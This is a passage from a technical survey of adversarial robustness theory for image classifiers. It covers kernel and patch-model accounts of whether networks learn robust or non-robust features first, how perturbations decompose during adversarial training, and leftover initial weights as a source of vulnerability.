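One way around the circularity is to deliberately add non-robust features to the images, as in an experiment described in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022). From the start of training, standard networks could classify almost perfectly using the added features alone. Networks trained against PGD learned them gradually and combined them with the features already in the images. This is clear evidence that standard networks can learn non-robust features first. It doesn't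 show that they do so on ordinary photographs, whose non-robust features may be much harder to learn than an added pattern that identifies the class almost without error.

### A trained network as a fixed kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, came to the opposite conclusion about the order. They started from the theory of extremely wide networks. As the width grows and the step size shrinks, each weight moves so little during training that the output f becomes a linear function of the weights. The *neural tangent kernel*,

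Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

then stays constant. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Let K be the table of kernel values for all pairs of training images, k(x) the list of values between x and each training image, and Y the list of labels. Training to the end with a squared-error loss gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ Y.

The matrix K has eigenvectors eᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training images, and there are as many eigenvectors as images. Writing K in terms of them splits the trained network into a sum of functions,

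f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (k(x)ᵀeᵢ) · (eᵢᵀY),

and Tsilivis and Kempe treat each of these as a feature. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the network has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of feature i. If one feature's eigenvalue is 100 times larger than another's, the network fits it 100 times sooner.

The same decomposition applies to attacks. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the gradients that the separate features would give. This split is exact for the gradient but not for a perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit, because the fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and taking signs does not preserve sums. The features' gradient directions also differ from image to image, unlike u and v in the patch model. The formula also omits the network's random output before training, which Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted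 when they compared real networks with the kernel.

Experiments tested the approximation on two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. Perturbations computed from the kernel alone lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks on the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data could compute these perturbations before the network is trained.

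Tsilivis and Kempe then measured each feature's accuracy as a classifier, with and without an attack on that feature. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust in both datasets and for several architectures. For one picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. Many other features were useful but non-robust, and looked random to people. Since networks learn the features with the largest eigenvalues first, Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that they fit useful, robust features before useful, non-robust ones. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) contains a proof that the leading kernel features are more robust.

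Robust kernel features were not enough to make a classifier robust. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features, a classifier of cars and planes gained some robustness. With the ten classes of MNIST, they could not reach worthwhile accuracy without giving up robustness. In the patch model, by contrast, a classifier that uses only the robust features is both accurate and robust.

The two accounts agree better on adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which changes as the network's weights change. During adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then almost stopped changing. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a greater share of the total than in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe take this to mean that the network depends more on its most robust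 features, although they had tested the robustness of the leading features only for fixed kernels.

### Following the order during training

Experiments on ordinary networks have had mixed results. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, a 2020 paper, describes training on images whose robust and non-robust features point to different classes, as in the permutation set. In the first few epochs, the share of predictions that followed the robust features rose to about 80%. It then fell sharply, while the share that followed the non-robust features rose slowly until it levelled off.

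This supports the view that networks learn robust features first. The later switch also conflicts with the patch model, where the first feature learned leaves almost no gradient for the other. The difference may arise because every input in the patch model contains its class's robust feature at full strength. In many real photographs, the visible content may be hard to recognize, and the loss on those images could lead the network to learn non-robust features later.

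The result also depended on batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch. Without it, the network relied only on the robust features throughout training, and when only non-robust features were useful, it did no better than guessing.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, used attacks to test whether the features a network relies on change during training. They repeatedly attacked a ResNet-34 during standard training on CIFAR-10 and counted how many correctly classified images the attacks made it misclassify. If the network learned robust features first, early attacks should fail more often. The success rate of ℓ∞ attacks rose slightly as clean accuracy went from 60% to 80%, then stayed roughly level. The success rate of attacks that rotate or shift the image showed no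 trend.

Wang and Horne conclude that networks use both kinds of feature from the start, and that the slight rise reflects growing use of non-robust ones. The test can't fully distinguish between the two explanations for an early success. A network that has just begun to learn often gives the top two classes similar scores, so a small perturbation can change its answer even if that answer is based on robust features.

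A different test in *Going Further* (2023) also counts against a fixed order. The researchers trained networks on the "robust" and "non-robust" datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, then measured transfer, meaning how well adversarial examples made on these networks fooled ten normally trained ones. If networks learned mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, transfer should fall during training on the "robust" dataset and rise during training on the "non-robust" one. Instead, both changed similarly, and stopping training early improved both. However, Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the "robust" dataset still use non-robust features, so the two groups of networks may have had more in common than the test assumes.

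### Where the disagreement is about definitions

The conflict between Li and Li's paper and Tsilivis and Kempe's comes partly from their different uses of "robust." Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if an attack can't push its accuracy to nearly zero. Suppose a feature's sign matches the label for 70% of inputs, and for 10% under attack. The feature passes their test, but the correlation of its sign with the label under attack is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so Ilyas and colleagues would call that sign non-robust. Some of the "robust" features that come first in the kernel account could therefore be non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

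The two accounts also divide a network differently. In the patch model without noise, a kernel that ignores patch order cannot distinguish between inputs of the same class with the same feature sizes. Since u and v always occur together, no eigenvector can separate them, and each kernel feature contains both. The question of whether u or v comes first therefore has no answer in terms of kernel features. Something similar may be true of photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes non-robust features that are dataset artefacts from those entangled with robust patterns. A network could learn the entangled features at the same time as the robust patterns they belong to.

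The kernel theory and the patch model also differ on factual questions, such as whether learning the first feature prevents a network from learning the second. In the patch model it does, because the features share one loss, which shrinks as the first feature is learned. In the kernel theory, each feature approaches its final size at its own rate, regardless of the others, so the network can still learn the second. The image experiments favour the kernel theory on this point, because standard networks score well above chance on both kinds of data, and networks trained on conflicting features switch from one kind to the other.

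Which kind of feature networks learn first probably depends on the data and the network. They learned planted non-robust features first, but in the conflicting images they learned robust features first, and removing batch normalization changed the outcome again. The growth race gives a reason to expect this variation, because its result depends on the sizes and numbers of the features and on the activation. The patch model's prediction would hold for photographs only if their non-robust features were dense enough, which nobody has measured directly.

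### Features that several classes share

The patch model also assumes that every class has its own robust feature. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies robust features that classes share, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. Its results concern the order in which adversarial training learns different robust features, so they don't show whether robust or non-robust features are learned first.

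A network's score for a class is a sum over the features in its last hidden layer, each multiplied by a weight. For each class, Wei and colleagues average each of these products over adversarial examples of that class, which gives a list of the features' average contributions to the class's score. They then compute the cosine similarity between the lists for every two classes and add up the positive values to get the class attribution similarity. Its maximum is 90, because ten classes form 90 ordered pairs. The table shows the class attribution similarity for CIFAR-10 networks at three points in adversarial training, with robust accuracy in brackets.

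| Point in training | Limit 8/255 | Limit 12/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

The similarity rises and then falls, and robust accuracy on test images peaks in between. The later decline in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting because robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Wei and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that the network comes to rely less on features that classes share. Early in training, wheels help a network tell cars from most other classes. Once the loss is small, the score that wheels add to "truck" keeps the loss from falling further, so the network shifts its weight to features that only cars have.

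They found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a transformer. The decline was much smaller when the training labels came partly from another network, whose labels can give a car some probability of being a truck. But shared features can't be the main source of robustness, because at 8/255 the last network had a much lower similarity than the network at epoch 10 and was still 5.6 points more robust. Wei and colleagues also report lower similarities for standard training, but they measured them on clean images, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

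Their theory shows why a stricter attack could remove shared features. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. Each feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, under the worst perturbation. An attack with limit ε reduces the margin from either type of feature by 2ε, because it can lower a feature of the correct class and raise one of the wrong class.

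A class's own feature separates it from both rivals, and so adds μ − 2ε to the average margin. Each shared feature separates it from only one rival, and the loss counts the rival that comes closest. What matters is therefore the smaller of two random values, whose mean is μ − σ/√π. The shared features help to lower the loss only if

ε < (μ − σ/√π)/2,

while the class's own feature helps up to ε = μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Between them, training sets the weight of the shared features to zero. Wei and colleagues prove that this is a mistake for accuracy: giving the shared features some weight, up to that of the class's own feature, always makes a correct answer under attack more likely.

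Shared features would also change the growth rules of the patch model. Suppose classes i and j have the same robust feature. In standard training, inputs of class i raise the feature's coefficient in a class-i neuron in proportion to 1 − probᵢ, and inputs of class j lower it in proportion to probᵢ. With ten classes and equal starting probabilities, the net factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a feature that only class i has, so both features grow at first. If the network comes to rely on the shared feature alone, it gives i and j a probability of one half each, and the two effects cancel. The coefficient then stops growing while the loss on both classes is still large, and only features that distinguish i from j can reduce the loss further.

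## How perturbations made during adversarial training split into components

The patch model is simple enough that what an attack adds to an input can be calculated exactly. An attack that follows the gradient moves each patch along the network's weight vectors, which are sums of features and a remainder from the random initialization. Li and Li use this to prove that, at every step of adversarial training on inputs without noise, each perturbed patch is a sum of robust features, non-robust features and directions of the initial weights. From this they derive growth rules for adversarial training that explain why the network stops learning non-robust features but keeps learning robust ones.

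### One attack step

The attack takes one gradient step that lowers the score F_y of the correct class y. By the chain rule, the gradient of F_y with respect to a patch xₚ is a sum over the neurons s of that class:

Σₛ σ′(⟨w_ys, xₚ⟩) · w_ys.

The slope σ′ is never negative, and it is zero for a neuron that doesn't respond to the patch. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the true class, and only the neurons that respond to the patch contribute. With an attack step size of η̃, the perturbation before clipping is

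δₚ = −η̃ · Σₛ σ′(⟨w_ys, xₚ⟩) · w_ys.

The next step is to write out the weight vectors. Let Rᵢᵣ be the part of the initial weights of neuron r of class i that is perpendicular to every feature. In adversarial training, the weights of neuron s of class y have the form

w_ys = Aₛ·u_y + Bₛ·v_y + Σ over j ≠ y of (Cₛⱼ·uⱼ + Dₛⱼ·vⱼ) + Σ over i and r of Eₛᵢᵣ·Rᵢᵣ.

This differs from the form under standard training only in the last sum. Under adversarial training, a neuron can contain the remainders R of all neurons, in amounts given by E, whereas under standard training it keeps its own remainder unchanged.

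Neuron s has inner product αAₛ with a clean robust patch α·u_y and βBₛ with a clean non-robust patch β·v_y. Substituting the weights into δₚ and adding the clean patch gives the coefficient of each direction in the perturbed patch. All sums in the table run over the neurons s of the true class.

| Direction | Coefficient in a robust patch | Coefficient in a non-robust patch |
|---|---|---|
| u_y, robust feature of the true class | α − min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(αAₛ)Aₛ} | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(βBₛ)Aₛ} |
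| v_y, non-robust feature of the true class | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(αAₛ)Bₛ} | β − min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(βBₛ)Bₛ} |
| uⱼ, robust feature of another class | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(αAₛ)Cₛⱼ} | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(βBₛ)Cₛⱼ} |
| vⱼ, non-robust feature of another class | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(αAₛ)Dₛⱼ} | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(βBₛ)Dₛⱼ} |
| Rᵢᵣ, an initial-weight direction | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(αAₛ)Eₛᵢᵣ} | −min{ε, η̃ Σ σ′(βBₛ)Eₛᵢᵣ} |

The term min{ε, …} represents the clipping. The attack removes some of the patch's feature, and removes more when the responding neurons rely on that feature more. It also subtracts some of everything else in those neurons' weights, including the true class's other feature, even though the clean patch doesn't contain it.

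This attack removes features but hardly ever adds new ones. The perturbation in the theorem on standard training replaced v_y with another class's non-robust feature. Here, the coefficients of other classes' features depend on C and D, which are only about 1/√d. Li and Li say their analysis extends to an attack that also raises the highest wrong score. Such an attack would add multiples of the wrong class's weight vectors. But that class's neurons barely respond to a clean patch, so their slopes are about 1/d, up to powers of log d, and a single step would still add very little of the wrong class's features. An attack with several steps, such as PGD, could add more, because the wrong class's neurons start to respond once the first steps have changed the patch. Li and Li leave such attacks to future work.

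### Why the form survives every training step

The table assumes that the weights have the stated form, and the weights learn from the perturbed patches. The training step follows the same rule as in standard training, with perturbed patches in place of clean ones. The proof therefore has to cover weights and perturbations together (Lemmas D.16 and D.17 in the paper). Call a vector *admissible* if it is a sum of multiples of the features and the directions Rᵢᵣ. The induction then goes as follows:

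1. At the start, every weight vector is admissible, since it consists of a part along the features and its own remainder.
2. If all weight vectors are admissible at some step, so is every perturbed patch. The clean patch is a multiple of a feature, and the attack adds multiples of weight vectors.
3. The training step adds multiples of perturbed patches to the old weights, so the new weight vectors are admissible too.

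The amounts E start at 1 for a neuron's own remainder and 0 for all others. An attack on an input of class y puts the remainders of the responding class-y neurons into the patch. The training step then passes these remainders on to every neuron that responds to the perturbed patch, whatever its class, so a neuron comes to contain the starting weights of other neurons.

With k classes and m neurons per class, there are 2k features and km initial-weight directions. For 10 classes, 50 neurons per class and d = 10,000, that is 520 directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, so the decomposition rules out almost every direction a perturbation could take. In the theory, km is also far smaller than d. In Li and Li's simulation, however, two classes with 100 neurons each give 204 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Any vector can then be written as a sum of this kind, so the simulation can't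 test the decomposition, although the feature coefficients in the table still describe what the attack does.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies simpler models whose loss depends on the input a only through its inner product with the weights, ⟨w, a⟩. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited and the loss is convex in that inner product, the worst perturbation provably points exactly along w or against it and has the maximum allowed length. A training step then adds a multiple of the data point and a multiple of w to the weights. For squared-error regression on data from one Gaussian distribution, Sabelli shows that the adversarial loss evolves as it would in standard training with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on the length of w, up to constant factors that don't depend on the dimension.

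Li and Li have no such formula for the worst perturbation, because their score is a nonlinear sum over many neurons. They approximate this perturbation with a single gradient step. Their attack also has an ℓ∞ limit, which requires clipping each coordinate separately, and the clipped perturbation may no longer be a sum of weight vectors. An ℓ2 limit would avoid this problem, because one can meet it by shortening the whole perturbation, which keeps it such a sum.

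### What clipping does to the initial-weight component

Each feature occupies its own coordinate, so clipping that coordinate to ε limits the feature's coefficient to ε, as the table shows. But a direction Rᵢᵣ spreads over all the coordinates that no feature occupies, with a typical size of 1/√d in each.

The last row of the table is therefore wrong in general. It caps the coefficient of Rᵢᵣ at ε, but clipping acts on coordinates, not coefficients. Suppose d = 10,000, ε = 1.2 and the coefficient of a single Rᵢᵣ is −10. Each coordinate then changes by about 0.1, far below the limit, so no clipping occurs and the coefficient stays at −10, whereas the formula would give −1.2.

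If the coefficient is large enough for some coordinates to exceed ε, clipping limits those coordinates to ε and leaves the others unchanged. The result is no longer a multiple of Rᵢᵣ, and in general it is not a sum of initial-weight directions either, so the second step of the induction fails.

Whether this happens depends on the attack's step size, which Li and Li set to d^c for some constant c between 0 and 1. Early in training all slopes are tiny, and the coordinates stay well below ε for any such c. Late in training, the active neurons are in the linear part of the activation, where the slope is 1. The coefficient of an active neuron's initial weights is then about d^c, and each coordinate of the perturbation changes by about

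d^c / √d = d^(c − 1/2),

again up to powers of log d. If c is below 1/2, this shrinks towards zero as d grows, and the decomposition holds. If c is above 1/2, the change grows with d until the clipping affects nearly every coordinate. For d = 10,000, the step size is 10 at c = 1/4 and 1,000 at c = 3/4, which gives typical changes of 0.1 and 10. The proof thus supports the decomposition throughout training only for the lower half of the range that Li and Li allow.

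The simulation uses a step size of 1,000 with d = 100, so c = 1.5, which is outside the range. Its starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a slope of 1 would change each coordinate by about 10, more than the limit of 1.2.

The feature rows of the table don't depend on any of this, because they use only the weights' coordinates along the features, which the clipping treats correctly regardless of the others. The min{ε, …} in these rows does need a small correction, since it limits only positive sums, while the actual clipping also stops negative sums at −ε.

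### Noise and borrowed proofs

When the data is noisy, the weights also contain some of the noise in the training patches, and an attack that follows the weights adds this noise to other inputs. Li and Li don't write out the perturbation for this case. Their formula for a neuron's weights includes the features, the noise in every training patch and that neuron's initial weights, but not the initial weights of the other neurons, which the attack also mixes into the perturbation.

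The formula may still hold despite this omission. If there are more than d training patches, their noise vectors almost surely span the whole space, so some combination of them can equal the missing terms. The coefficients of the noise would then no longer measure how much of each training patch the network has memorized.

Many of the lemmas on adversarial training have one-line proofs that rely on similarity to the standard case, but the logic doesn't always carry over completely. In standard training, a neuron of class i can't gain the robust feature uⱼ of another class, because inputs of class j contain only positive amounts of uⱼ and each step subtracts them. After an attack, the non-robust patches of class j can contain a negative amount of uⱼ, as the table shows, and subtracting it makes the coefficient grow. This effect may well be too small to matter, but showing that would require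 a bound on its size, which the argument from signs doesn't provide.

### Two phases

The simulation's numbers (α = 2, β = 1, ε = 1.2 and an attack step of 1,000) show how the perturbation changes during training. The slope of the activation at z is z² here, up to z = 1. With one neuron per class, and counting only the effect of each feature on its own patch, a non-robust patch keeps

β̃ = 1 − min{1.2, 1000·B³}

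of its feature, and a robust patch keeps

α̃ = 2 − min{1.2, 4000·A³}.

When A and B are both 0.01, the attack barely changes the patches, leaving 0.999 of the non-robust patch's 1 and 1.996 of the robust patch's 2. When B is 0.1, the attack removes exactly 1.0 from the non-robust patch, which erases the non-robust feature. When A is 0.1 and B is near zero, the unclipped step would remove 4.0 from the robust patch, but clipping limits the removal to 1.2, leaving 0.8.

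The growth rules have the same form as in standard training, but they use the sizes after the attack instead of the clean ones. With one robust patch and 15 non-robust ones, the sums of cubes in the rules for A and B become α̃³ and 15β̃³. The table lists both sums for several values of each coefficient.

| Value of the coefficient | Non-robust patch keeps | Sum in the rule for B | Robust patch keeps | Sum in the rule for A |
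|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 15.0 | 1.996 | 8.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.973 | 13.8 | 1.892 | 6.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.488 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Li and Li divide the process into two phases. In the first, all coefficients are small, the attack is weak, and training proceeds almost as it would without an attack, with B growing faster than A. The second phase begins when B is large enough for the attack to erase the non-robust feature. The patches then contain nothing for B to learn from, so B stops growing. Because ε is smaller than α, the attack can't fully erase the robust feature, and A keeps growing.

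The attack still slows A down a lot. Once the clipping takes effect, the sum in its rule is 0.512 instead of 8, so A grows at only 6.4% of the rate it would have at the same A without an attack. This fraction is (1 − ε/α)³, which is close to 1 only if the robust feature is much larger than the limit.

For about the first 150 of the simulation's 1,000 epochs, the network learned mainly non-robust features. This was enough for perfect clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed at zero. After that, the non-robust features grew more slowly, and the robust features and robust accuracy began to rise. The simplified rule for B gives about the same time for this slowdown. If the largest B starts at 0.025, as it typically does in this simulation, it reaches 0.08 at about step 120 and 0.09 at about step 196. The agreement may be partly luck, since the estimate uses a single neuron and leaves out the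 initial weights.

The same calculation gives the level at which B stops growing. The attack erases the non-robust feature when η̃ times the sum of B³ over the neurons is about 1. For a step size of d^c, this happens when B is about d^(−c/3). Li and Li state a smaller bound of d^(−c), which can't be right for c above 1/2, because B starts at about d^(−1/2) and grows. With d = 10,000 and c = 3/4, B starts at about 0.01 and stops at about 0.1, while the stated bound is 0.001. Both expressions shrink to zero as d grows, so B still ends up small relative to A, but d^(−c/3) shrinks much more slowly than d^(−c).

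The proof for the first phase again uses the tensor power lemma, which requires a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. Under attack the ratio changes, because the rate for B falls to zero. One fix is to end the comparison earlier, for instance when the attack removes a tenth of the non-robust feature. For large d, a coefficient that starts near 1/√d spends most of the time before it grows large at very small values, where the attack has little effect.

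### A cross term that the growth rules leave out

The growth rules treat A and B separately, as in standard training. This separation is exact in standard training because a clean patch contains only one of the two features. A perturbed patch contains both, and a neuron that uses both features responds to both.

Take a single neuron with A = 0.05 and B = 0.1. Its inner product with a clean robust patch is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the slope is 0.01 and the attack subtracts 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times the weight vector. This removes 0.5 of the robust feature and adds −1.0 of the non-robust feature, both within the limit. The perturbed patch is 1.5·u − 1.0·v, and the neuron's response to it is

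0.05 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025.

The initial-weight component lowers the response further, so the neuron switches off and learns nothing from this patch. Under the rule without the cross term, its response would be 0.075 and A would keep growing.

The same neuron also switches off on the non-robust patches. Its inner product with a clean non-robust patch is also 0.1, so the attack subtracts the same vector, which leaves −0.5·u and again gives a response of −0.025. If this were the only neuron of its class, it would learn nothing more from that class's inputs.

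More generally, as long as nothing reaches the limit, the response of a single neuron to an attacked robust patch is

αA − η̃ · σ′(αA) · (A² + B²).

The simplified rule keeps A² in the bracket and drops B². This is harmless if B is much smaller than A, but B becomes larger than A in the first phase. When B is 0.1, the response reaches zero at an A of only about 0.042. A neuron that has learned the non-robust feature in the first phase therefore can't easily learn the robust feature in the second.

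In a wide network, about a quarter of the neurons start with a positive A and a negative B, and these never learn the non-robust feature from clean patches. Their B stays small, so the cross term hardly affects them, and they can learn the robust feature while other neurons encode the non-robust one. The second phase probably depends on these neurons, but Li and Li's proof doesn't treat them separately. It derives the simplified rules by referring to the standard case, which has no cross term.

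### Other theories of learning under attack

Three other analyses also follow what a network learns during adversarial training, but they treat the perturbation differently. Their inputs consist of a class signal and random noise, without a non-robust feature that would be useful on new inputs. These analyses are therefore more relevant to when adversarial training fails than to how robust and non-robust features compete.

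Li and Li (2025) first posted the oldest of the three papers, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, in 2023, before their work on the patch model with two kinds of features. They ask why adversarial training leads to robust overfitting while clean accuracy stays high. In their model, each input has one patch with a signal of size α, whose sign gives the class, and the other patches are noise. The training attack may change only the signal patch, and only along the signal. They assume this form of the perturbation here, but they derive it in their other paper.

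In this model the attack can erase almost the whole signal. If it removes 99% of the signal and the activation is cubic, attacked inputs contribute a millionth (0.01³) as much as clean ones to the growth of the signal's coefficient. The network first learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs, then nearly stops learning it. To classify the attacked training inputs, it memorizes the noise in each one. Li and Li prove that the clean test error and the robust training error both approach zero, while the robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1). In a simulation with 20 training inputs, clean test accuracy was 98.5%. Robust accuracy was 100% on the training inputs and 17.5% on new ones.

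The opposite happens in the patch model with two kinds of features, where the network learns robust features and its overlap with the training noise stays small. The main difference is how much of the signal the attack leaves. If much of the robust feature survives, the network can keep learning from it, but if almost none survives, the network can lower the loss only by memorizing noise. Wei and colleagues attributed the same kind of overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could drop shared features and memorize noise at the same time.

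*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) builds on that model and keeps its restriction on the training attack. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher on perturbed inputs. In the paper's data, most training inputs have a robust feature that the student can learn, while a few have a different robust feature that it can't represent. If the teacher is confident about those few inputs, the student can match the teacher's probabilities only by memorizing the inputs' noise. The student's robust test error is then at least 1/2 − o(1), even on inputs with the feature it did learn, because an attacker can exploit the memorized noise. If the teacher is uncertain about those few inputs, the student doesn't learn the noise and its robust test error approaches zero.

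Lee and Chung looked for such inputs in CIFAR-10 by training 60 robust networks of each design. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, compared with 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. This supports the idea that whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network. They also compared two teachers, using five distillation methods with each. Students of a teacher that was very confident on the hard images had an average robust accuracy of 40.68% against AutoAttack, and their accuracy under PGD fell 7.23 points from its peak. Students of an uncertain teacher averaged 50.59% against AutoAttack, and their accuracy under PGD fell 0.53 points. The two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but across a larger collection of teachers, uncertainty on the hard images was also associated with more robust students.

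*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer in which attention determines how much each patch counts. The attacker may change every patch in any direction, by up to ε in ℓ2 norm, and the worst perturbation changes at each training step. The paper tracks how the weights respond to one fixed perturbed version of each patch throughout training, instead of decomposing the worst perturbation. A perturbed signal patch is no longer perpendicular to the noise patches, so cross terms also appear here. The proof gives explicit bounds on these terms, which show that the signal dominates when ε is small.

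The result depends on how ε compares with the length of the signal, ‖μ‖. If ε is below about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. For larger ε, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays spread almost evenly over the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The transformer can still become robust, but this requires a stronger signal and more training steps. In both cases the bound on the robust test error depends on the factor (1 − ε/‖μ‖)², whose role is similar to that of (1 − ε/α)³ in the patch model. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

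In simulations, attention concentrated almost entirely on the signal patch when ε was 2% of the signal's length. At 10% it remained spread out, although the training loss still fell to zero, and at 50% the loss no longer fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the limit on all classifiers, but that theorem applies only when ε is at least 100% of the signal's length. Training therefore failed at half the smallest ε for which their theory makes failure unavoidable.

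## The component that comes from the initial weights

A trained network still contains some of the random numbers it started from. In the patch model without noise, these numbers make up the remainder R, which standard training never changes. Other networks also keep such a remainder, which lets an attacker change their output without using any pattern in the data.

### Directions that receive no gradient

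A neuron in the first layer takes the inner product of its weights w with the input x, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x. Suppose one pixel is 0 in every training image. The gradient for its weight is then 0 at every step, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If an attacker brightens that pixel, the output changes by an amount that depends on that random value.

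The same is true of any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs, even one that mixes many pixels. But a pixel with a constant nonzero value, such as 0.5, does receive a gradient unless one first subtracts the average image from every input.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how small a perturbation along such directions can be and still flip a network's answer. Their network has m neurons and computes

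N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. The entries of each wᵢ start as random draws with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, while gradient descent trains the wᵢ. The training inputs lie in a linear subspace that leaves h of the d dimensions unused. The theorems make no other assumption about how many inputs there are or how they are arranged.

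The first theorem gives a lower bound on the length of the gradient of N with respect to the input, counting only the unused directions. If k of the m neurons respond to x, this length is at least √(kh/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−h/16). When half the neurons respond and half the dimensions are unused, the bound is about 0.35. For comparison, an input whose coordinates are around 1 has a length of about √d, or 100 for d = 10,000. A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the answer flips, because neurons can switch on or off as the input changes.

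### A perturbation that works for every input

The second theorem therefore constructs a specific perturbation. Let ŵᵢ be the part of neuron i's weights that lies in the unused directions. For an input with a positive output, the perturbation is

z = −c · Σ sign(uᵢ) · ŵᵢ,

with a positive constant c, and for a negative output the sign is reversed. Adding z changes the input of neuron i by −c · sign(uᵢ) · ‖ŵᵢ‖², plus cross terms from the other neurons. The squared length ‖ŵᵢ‖² is about h/d, while the cross terms, leaving out the factor c, add up to about √(hm)/d. With d = 10,000, h = 5,000 and m = 10, these are 0.5 and 0.02. Neurons with negative output weights therefore receive a larger input and those with positive output weights a smaller one, and both effects lower N.

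z points in the same direction for all inputs that the network assigns to the same class, and only its length depends on the input. The proof doesn't use the gradient at x, the more obvious choice, because that gradient includes only the neurons that are active at x, and Melamed and colleagues could not guarantee that the others would stay inactive.

The theorem bounds the length of z by

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/h),

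where k′ is the number of responding neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x). If these are a quarter of all neurons and half the dimensions are unused, the bound is 64 times |N(x)|. A rough count that also includes the responding neurons of the other sign, and ignores the cross terms, gives about 3 times |N(x)|, so the bound is probably very loose.

Melamed and colleagues argue that N(x) stays small for at least some training inputs, because training almost stops once the smallest output is of order log² d. Since the input length, √d, grows much faster than any power of log d, the perturbation becomes tiny compared with the input as d increases. With the constants in the theorem, however, d must be very large before this happens. At d = 10,000, an output of 1 gives a bound of 64 on the perturbation, against an input length of 100.

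The proof also requires h to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation. They report that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of its variance. Even if the images did not vary at all along the other 2,856 dimensions, the theorem would cover only networks with at most eight neurons. The images do vary a little along them, so the weights there receive some gradient and training can change them. The theorem assumes this variation is exactly zero. It also covers only flat subspaces and perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm.

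### Smaller starting weights and regularization

If the vulnerability comes from leftover weights, shrinking those weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient in the unused directions is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the starting weights. With a variance of about 1/d² instead of 1/d, this gradient is at most 1/√d. A perturbation along these directions then has to be about as long as the input to change an output of around 1.

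ℓ2 regularization adds λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss. Each training step then multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The loss keeps rebuilding weights that help to classify the data, but nothing rebuilds the leftover ones. This can take a long time, though. Reaching the same bound of 1/√d on the gradient at d = 10,000 means shrinking these weights by a factor of 141. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that takes about 99,000 steps.

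Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on small datasets that can be plotted, such as seven points on a line in the plane. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Smaller starting weights or regularization moved the boundary much further from the points.

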